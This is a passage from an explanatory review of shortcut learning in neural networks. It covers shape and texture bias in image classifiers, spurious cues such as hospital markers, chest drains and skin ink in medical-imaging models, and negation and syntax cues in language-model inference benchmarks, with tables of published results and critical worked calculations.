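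There is good evidence for the second fault. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture only from the background raised shape bias, although the object's shape hadn't changed. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment, where the networks' texture bias was weaker when textures were cut to the object's outline and placed on a white background.

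Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape (the overall outline) by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an eye or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons.

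The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
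| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but little more than a quarter after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

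But the comparison is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still manage with half of it. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network apart from the loss of shape. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Their tests with two features suppressed at once are stronger evidence, because networks did better when mainly shape was left than when mainly texture was.

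### How much of the 2018 claim survives

Older CNNs did usually label those particular images by texture, while people labeled them by shape, but this result no longer supports the conclusion that the networks rely on texture in ordinary photographs. Some later researchers have adjusted their wording accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, describes its own model's higher score as a shift in preference, not as proof of reduced reliance on texture.

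Part of the dispute is about how to distinguish texture from shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, so if a network recognised one small bottle by its outline, its answer would have counted as "texture". Burgert and colleagues would call that outline local shape. Both papers are compatible with a network that collects small pieces of evidence and makes little use of how they fit together. However, people also did well on the 3 × 3 shuffle, so recognising an ordinary photograph evidently doesn't require an intact outline.

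Some of the disagreement is needless and comes from the word "inherently". The 2018 paper had already attributed the texture bias to the training data and shown that the same architecture could learn to prefer shape when trained on restyled pictures, so Burgert and colleagues don't contradict it by rejecting the idea that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture.

### Hairless cats and marble lions

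Cats with elephant skin don't exist, unlike cows on beaches, which are rare but legitimate. An image of such a cat has no correct label, so the score measures a network's preference for shape or texture rather than its accuracy. Style transfer also changes the look of the whole picture, so the network faces an unfamiliar kind of image as well as an unfamiliar pairing.

A Sphynx cat is a much better example because it has a cat's shape but bare, wrinkled skin, and the right answer is clearly "cat". A network can learn both features separately. ImageNet, for instance, has a class for the Mexican hairless dog but none for hairless cats. A developer could compare accuracy on Sphynx cats and furry cats in similar poses and settings, and a large gap would suggest that the network depends too much on fur. None of the experiments above included this comparison, so a developer can't infer from a low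 shape bias how often the network would get a Sphynx wrong.

Networks shouldn't necessarily ignore texture, either. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures. Burgert and colleagues found the strongest reliance on texture in satellite images, where texture may be a core feature because the surface pattern can distinguish a field from a housing estate.

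A marble lion has the shape of a lion but the surface of stone. A program that counts wildlife should rely on the surface here, because a network with a perfect shape bias would count the statue as an animal.

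## Hospital markers, chest drains and skin markings in medical images

Medical images often contain traces of a patient's care as well as signs of disease. An X-ray can show which hospital took it or that a doctor has already inserted a tube, and a model can use either to predict the diagnosis. The studies described here tested models on collections of images, not on treatment decisions, so they show a risk to patients but not that any patient was harmed.

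### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays also work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained a separate network to identify which system an X-ray came from.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Hospital named correctly |
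|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

Recognising the hospital helps a model predict pneumonia because about one in three Mount Sinai X-rays was labelled as pneumonia, compared with one in 83 at the NIH. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

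Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the two systems' X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. Counting ties as half,

AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

The researchers got 0.861 when they tried this on their test images, which had slightly different proportions.

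The next table shows the AUCs of networks that did receive the images.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient and an NIH patient. Doing better on those comparisons doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows which hospital the patient is in.

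At Indiana the same network scored 0.815, well below 0.931 but still the highest of the three networks. Pooling the data therefore didn't clearly make the network worse, but it did make its score on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on misleading. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two larger hospital systems and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between them. The "hospital alone" column gives the AUC, calculated from the prevalences, for a program that predicts pneumonia using only the patient's hospital system.

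| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | Hospital alone | Pooled test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled score rose whenever the hospital became more informative, which is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The decline at Indiana is less certain because the 95% intervals for the first and third rows there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

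Zech and colleagues measured the loss in performance at new sites. But the pooled data also contain a rare combination: NIH patients with pneumonia account for under 1% of the X-rays. A network that relies on the hospital will tend to score these patients too low, so a single cut-off for both hospitals could miss them.

### What gives the hospital away

Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. Covering the token might not stop a model from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough for a model to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. This probably overstates how widely the clues are spread, because a deep network's score for one region also depends on the surrounding image.

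A network could tell apart portable X-rays from two departments within Mount Sinai, correctly identifying all 5,805 from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department in the test set. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

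Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a patient's department is another possible shortcut within one hospital. But even a network that identified the department perfectly would gain almost nothing from it, because the emergency department took only 7% of these X-rays. Ranking patients by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51.

Part of the difference in prevalence between hospitals came from labelling. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays marked one as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. A network that recognised the hospital was therefore partly predicting how the X-ray had been labelled. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

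### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Some shortcuts work at every hospital but still make a model useless for diagnosis. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is usually easier to see on an X-ray than the air, but it appears only after a doctor has decided to treat the patient, so a model that relies on it can miss untreated cases.

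*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present.

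| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | Not reported |

An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. An emergency department would therefore want the network for patients without a drain, but it does much worse on them than its overall score suggests. These patients are a clear example of a rare combination because they have a familiar disease without the drain that usually accompanies it. The failure occurs even in data from the same hospital that supplied the training images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model on its overall score, and that patients could then be harmed.

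The published figures don't quite fit together. If both groups of patients are compared with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC must equal the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by size:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906

An overall score of 0.87 would mean that only about 59% of the cases had drains, unless the comparisons used different negative X-rays. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used drain labels for 3,543 pneumothorax cases from the same NIH collection and found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. They note that studies disagree on the share and that non-experts supplied some of their labels. The true share is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large whatever the share.

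Cases without drains may be harder to see, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Olesen and colleagues found better evidence by training networks on the NIH data and on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. The networks were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, and in CheXpert this held even for patients who had no pneumothorax.

The labels may also encourage the shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some NIH images taken after treatment still have a positive label. If the lung has re-expanded, the drain may be the only visible reason to answer "pneumothorax", and training rewards a network for using it. The paper therefore repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

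### A difference between men and women

Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. Researchers had looked for an anatomical cause, such as the shadow of the breasts, but had not found one.

Drains seem to explain much of the difference between the sexes. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The networks' AUCs differed significantly between the sexes on ordinary test data, but not when Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains in the test data. A gap could still exist without being statistically significant, and they acknowledge that differences in the patients' other illnesses could have contributed.

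A developer who knew only about the performance gap between the sexes might collect more X-rays of one sex or adjust the scores, but neither would stop the network from using chest drains as a cue. The result shows that a network can perform worse on one sex because of a cue that has nothing to do with sex.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. The source matched the label in every case, so the networks had no examples from which to learn the difference between the source of an image and signs of the disease.

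The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but performed only half as well on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on data from a single region didn't solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images, in which positives and negatives came from two related collections, the networks again scored high on images from those collections and low on images from other sources.

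The researchers tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks did no better at the new site. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of a positive case did not cause it.

When the researchers swapped the left-or-right markers between positive and negative X-rays, the networks' predicted odds of COVID-19 changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks were using patients' positioning. These edits are stronger evidence than an attribution map because they show how the prediction changes when the cue changes.

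DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of the disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They attribute the half lost in Spain to shortcuts and argue that some of the remainder also came from cues that exist at both sites, such as the patient's position. That is plausible but not certain, since a network could also lose accuracy at a new hospital because real signs look different on that hospital's scanners. The warning about shared cues is still important, because a test at a new hospital can't expose a shortcut that also works there, such as chest drains.

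Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks designed to respond to a particular cue could separate positive from negative X-rays. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain cues that were not tested.

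The COVID-19 studies show a risk to patients at new hospitals, but the documented harm is mostly wasted research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Surgical ink on the skin

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 skin images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions without ink and again with it, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published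 percentages.

| Pictures of the same lesions | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The researchers compared each lesion with and without ink, so neither differences between patients nor a change of hospital can explain the result. They suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images.

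The AUC fell by less than 0.05, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If ink raises every score by a similar amount, the order hardly changes, but many more moles cross the fixed threshold for an alarm. A clinic could partly correct this by raising the threshold, but only if it marked every mole.

The network also produced fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on the original pictures without ink. Something else near the moles may have caused false alarms, or the network may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the frame.

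One objection is that ink can be real evidence. If doctors mark the moles that worry them, a marked mole is more likely to be a melanoma, and it is reasonable for a classifier to give it a higher score. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* notes that doctors might have been more likely to outline suspicious lesions in its own data.

Treating a doctor's ink as evidence of melanoma is still a poor basis for a second opinion, because it counts the doctor's suspicion twice. Suppose the odds that a mole is a melanoma are 1 to 20, and a doctor's suspicion triples them to 3 to 20, a probability of 13%. If the classifier triples them again because of the ink, they become 9 to 20, or 31%, although nobody has learned anything new about the mole. In the experiment, the ink didn't indicate suspicion, because the researchers had photographed every lesion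 with and without it.

False alarms of this kind could lead to unnecessary operations, and the network was already approved for use. The study measured only the network's answers, though, so it doesn't show that anyone had such an operation. A classifier could also miss a melanoma because nobody has marked it, which is potentially more dangerous. The study included only 23 melanomas, too few to show much about this error.

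Pictures of cancerous lesions often include a ruler for scale, and according to a similar, widely repeated story, a model learned that a ruler means cancer. Weird Universe's *AI and the ruler* traces the story to a 2018 article in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*, which lists pen markings and rulers among the variations that training images should include. The ruler story therefore has a source, unlike the tank story, but the ink experiment is much better evidence of how such objects affect a diagnosis.

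### Beer drinkers' knees and tissue slides

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They deliberately chose a task that should be impossible, since nothing in a knee is known to reveal either habit. The networks still reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, which the researchers linked to other information in the images, such as differences between clinics and their equipment.

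The networks did this on held-out images from the same collection, so no new site was involved. The study put no patient at risk, but it is a warning about research that claims to find unexpected signs of disease in medical images. An AUC of 0.73, close to what Zech and colleagues got for pneumonia within the NIH data, doesn't by itself show that the body contains the information.

Pathologists face the same problem with tissue slides, because laboratories stain and scan them differently. Many now use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on slides and reused for many tasks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre that supplied a slide. They also calculated an index that exceeds 1 when biological features outweigh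 the centre. Only one model scored above 1, by a small margin.

Features can encode the centre without the diagnosis depending on it, because a classifier trained on them could ignore that information. However, the researchers found that errors in identifying cancer types often came from confusion with other types from the same centre. This can happen among centres already in the training data. It poses a risk to patients, though harm has not been demonstrated. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting results separately by factors such as scanner and treatment status.

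### Patient groups missing from the records

A hospital can report accuracy by scanner or sex only if somebody has recorded them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised groups of cases within a label. A model can do badly on such groups without using any shortcut. For example, one network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

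Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, propose CAPRA, a method for hospitals with incomplete records. It uses classifiers to estimate attributes such as age range or image quality from the picture, then calibrates these estimates on a small set of patients with complete records. A developer can use the estimates in place of missing group labels.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for four correction methods without and with CAPRA. DPE combines several varied classifiers.

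| Method | Eye photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 51.5 → 69.9 | 20.5 → 33.2 | 48.1 → 61.4 |
| JTT | 60.3 → 73.2 | 27.6 → 41.0 | 61.5 → 66.9 |
| DFR | 65.7 → 70.4 | 26.8 → 28.0 | 77.7 → 74.5 |
| DPE | 66.9 → 79.0 | 39.1 → 49.4 | 69.6 → 71.5 |

CAPRA usually helped, but DFR without it gave the best result on chest X-rays. Adding CAPRA also lowered DFR's average accuracy across the two chest X-ray classes from 89.5% to 81.0%. Group DRO's large gains partly reflect a weak starting point, since Li and colleagues say their version was poorly suited to data without group labels.

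CAPRA also needs a list of attributes to estimate. For chest X-rays, the list included sex, age and view angle. A network's reliance on chest drains could go unnoticed unless someone added drains to the list.

Clustering can find groups that nobody has listed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so a person looking through the images would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants were almost equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

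Olesen and colleagues refined the approach and found a cue they had not known about. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they ranked clusters of images by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's predicted probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). They then labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters by whether heart monitor cables were visible.

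| Patients | Cables in the best cluster | Cables in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The network did best on diseased lungs with cables and worst on healthy lungs with cables, as one would expect if it treated cables as a sign of atelectasis. The researchers had to label only 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of disease and cables (present or absent), instead of the whole collection. But they did not edit the cables out or test the network on pictures where cables were equally common in healthy and diseased lungs, so this shortcut is less certain than the one with drains.

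*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training tends to make networks discard variation irrelevant to the task, such as differences in how a scanner takes a picture. Clustering a network's features can't reveal a difference the network has discarded. This is a serious problem for finding faults such as slight blurring, which can hide a disease without leaving a clear trace in the features. It matters less for finding shortcuts, because a network can't base its answer on a cue that its features no longer contain.

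## Word cues and sentence patterns in language models

A shortcut in text can be as small as one word. The best-studied examples come from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). If the premise is "The shop is shut every Sunday", the hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays" follows from it (entailment), "The shop opened last Sunday" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The shop sells bread" may or may not be true (neutral).

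Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the large datasets, and they could easily contradict a premise by denying it with a negative word. In MultiNLI, a widely used dataset, one premise mentions a clash about art, and the hypothesis that contradicts it begins "there is no". Words such as "never" and "nobody" therefore became a cue for contradiction. The cue is spurious because a hypothesis with "never" can also follow from a premise, as in the shop example.

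### Negation in MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues sorted examples into six groups, according to which of three labels each had and whether its hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The table combines their figures with counts from *Mind the GAP* (2024), with the neutral total calculated by subtraction.

| Label | Negation word in the hypothesis | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
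| Contradiction | No | 57,498 |
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 |
| Entailment | No | 67,376 |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 |
| Neutral | Yes or no (two groups) | 68,622 |
| All | | 206,175 |

About 16% of the contradictions contain a negation word, compared with 2% of the entailments. A negation word is therefore informative when it appears, but most contradictions don't have one. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every picture has a background associated with one of the two labels.

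Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on these examples. Standard training gave 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% worst-group accuracy, although the model correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Unlike on Waterbirds, stopping after three passes through the data instead of 20 made almost no difference (82.8% and 66.0%). Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points.

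The 17-point gap doesn't by itself show that BERT relied on negation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation, even though entailments with negation are the smallest group. Neutral pairs may simply be harder. Bell and colleagues' measure K was slightly negative for MultiNLI, which also suggests that the cue isn't the main source of difficulty. A better test would be to remove the negation word and check whether the model's answer changes.

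### Word overlap mistaken for entailment

Other researchers had already found that models could do much better than chance on such datasets from the hypothesis alone. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that compare the two sentences. They tested three rules, each of which answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise in a certain way:

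- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The rule wrongly concludes from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise. From "The doctor near the actor danced", the rule concludes that "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the rule concludes that "The artist slept".

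These rules work well on ordinary data. Among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that supported the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could account for them with a second shortcut, "negation means contradiction". That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000.

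Their test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from 30 sentence templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that made plausible sentences. When an item depended on a particular use of a verb, they used only verbs with at least 50 training examples of each relevant use. HANS therefore tests mostly familiar words in unusual but legitimate combinations.

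The next table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged from the published scores for each kind of sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 100% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test, but it got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet other work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the training data had not taught it how to use this knowledge for inference. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognise birds but gave too much weight to backgrounds.

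HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Linguists scored 97%, but crowd workers scored 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. However, the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not following the three rules.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data largely fixed BERT's errors without lowering its score on MultiNLI. To see whether BERT had only memorised the templates, the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the added data. BERT still got the subject–object swaps right when they were left out. But when all the added passive sentences were labelled "not entailed", BERT learned that label as a new shortcut for passives and got every entailed one wrong.

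These results describe models from 2019 and earlier. *UNMASK* later tested RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT with more extensive pretraining. After standard training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, compared with about 52% for BERT. Better pretraining evidently helped a lot, but RoBERTa is also an old, small model, so we can infer little from its remaining errors about the large language models of 2026.

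### Removing a cue to see whether it matters

UNMASK is an automatic method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word", each written as short code that can check any text. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, these tests reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

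The next step tests whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples with as few changes as possible to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. A second language model checks the rewrite, and the method measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right answer.

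The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability when removed | Models that pass the test for reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
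| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "All"-type word in one sentence, "none"-type word in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

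This is evidence, unavailable from the MultiNLI accuracies, that both models rely on negation words, though the effect is moderate. RoBERTa still relies on shared words too, despite its better score on HANS.

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with a label, yet neither model passed the test for using it. The researchers take this as proof that a correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than removing either of two patterns for which BERT did pass the test. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

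Film reviews provide a better control. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" were strongly associated with the rating, but replacing them while keeping the opinion the same changed BERT's answers by less than one point on average. The method found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns tested, so it doesn't flag every word that correlates with a label.

UNMASK can't determine which patterns are irrelevant to the task. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it listed mentions of race and religion as spurious, which seems right. But it also listed insults such as "idiot", which are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, and removing those had the largest effect of all.

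The patterns can still replace group labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups found by UNMASK raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% achieved earlier with hand-made labels. Automatic labels worked much less well in Delzer and Bender's image experiments, perhaps because a program can check for a word more easily than for a watermark. But UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short piece of code, which excludes many differences of topic and style. Its rewrites may also change other things about a sentence, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits.

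### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

The grammar of a request to a large language model may be a cue to the request's subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If many geography questions have this pattern, a model might answer "France" based on the pattern and the name alone.

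To create such a link deliberately, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of openly available language models, on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own grammatical pattern. They worded the sentences vaguely, writing for example that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. Then they tested each fact with its usual pattern and with one from another subject area. A question about a place's country in the pattern for genres, for instance, combines two familiar parts in a new way.

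They also made four altered versions of every prompt to separate pattern from meaning. The examples below come from their simpler illustration about Paris, and the scores are for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Version | Example | What it keeps | Usual pattern | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Pattern and meaning | 94% | 40% |
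| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Pattern and meaning | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | Pattern | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Meaning | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by 54 points when the pattern came from another domain. It fell by 51 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 41 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, so greater size did not prevent the drop. The high score with antonyms shows that the model often gave the learned answer even when it no longer fit the sentence.

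In a controlled experiment by Shaib and colleagues, a model's accuracy collapsed when random words filled a familiar grammatical pattern, so grammar alone was not enough for it to answer correctly. Their paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was evidently not typical of this experiment. The model they tested seems to have learned something between exact wording and pure grammar, such as the general style of a sentence.

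The vague wording also makes the 54-point drop hard to interpret. If a sentence says only that a person is associated with something, the answer could be a birthplace, a religion or an occupation, and the sentence pattern may be the only sign of which fact the researchers want. A model that follows the pattern is using the best evidence it has, and there is no clear reason to name a country when the pattern indicates a genre. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect sentence patterns with subjects, but not that it would ignore a clear question.

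### Looking for the same link in existing models

Shaib and colleagues next tested existing models on clear tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet. The prompts came from FlanV2, a training collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of templates. They didn't know exactly which inputs had appeared with which templates in a model's training, so they used the model's answers as a proxy. If the model answered an input correctly with a template, they counted the pair as in-domain, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then replaced words in the template with synonyms and tested the model again.

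On tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% on the in-domain pairs and 48% on the cross-domain pairs. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

There is a more basic problem, which also affects the OLMo result. Sorting prompts by whether the model got them right can produce such a gap without any link between templates and subjects. Suppose one template is clear and gives 90% accuracy on every subject, while another is confusing and gives 40%. Synonyms don't change these rates, and all answers are independent. As in the study, inputs that the model gets right with both templates drop out. The remaining in-domain pairs are then 54% of inputs with the clear template and 4% with the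 confusing one, and the cross-domain pairs are 10% and 60%. The expected scores with synonyms are

in-domain: (0.54 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.4) / 0.58 = 87%

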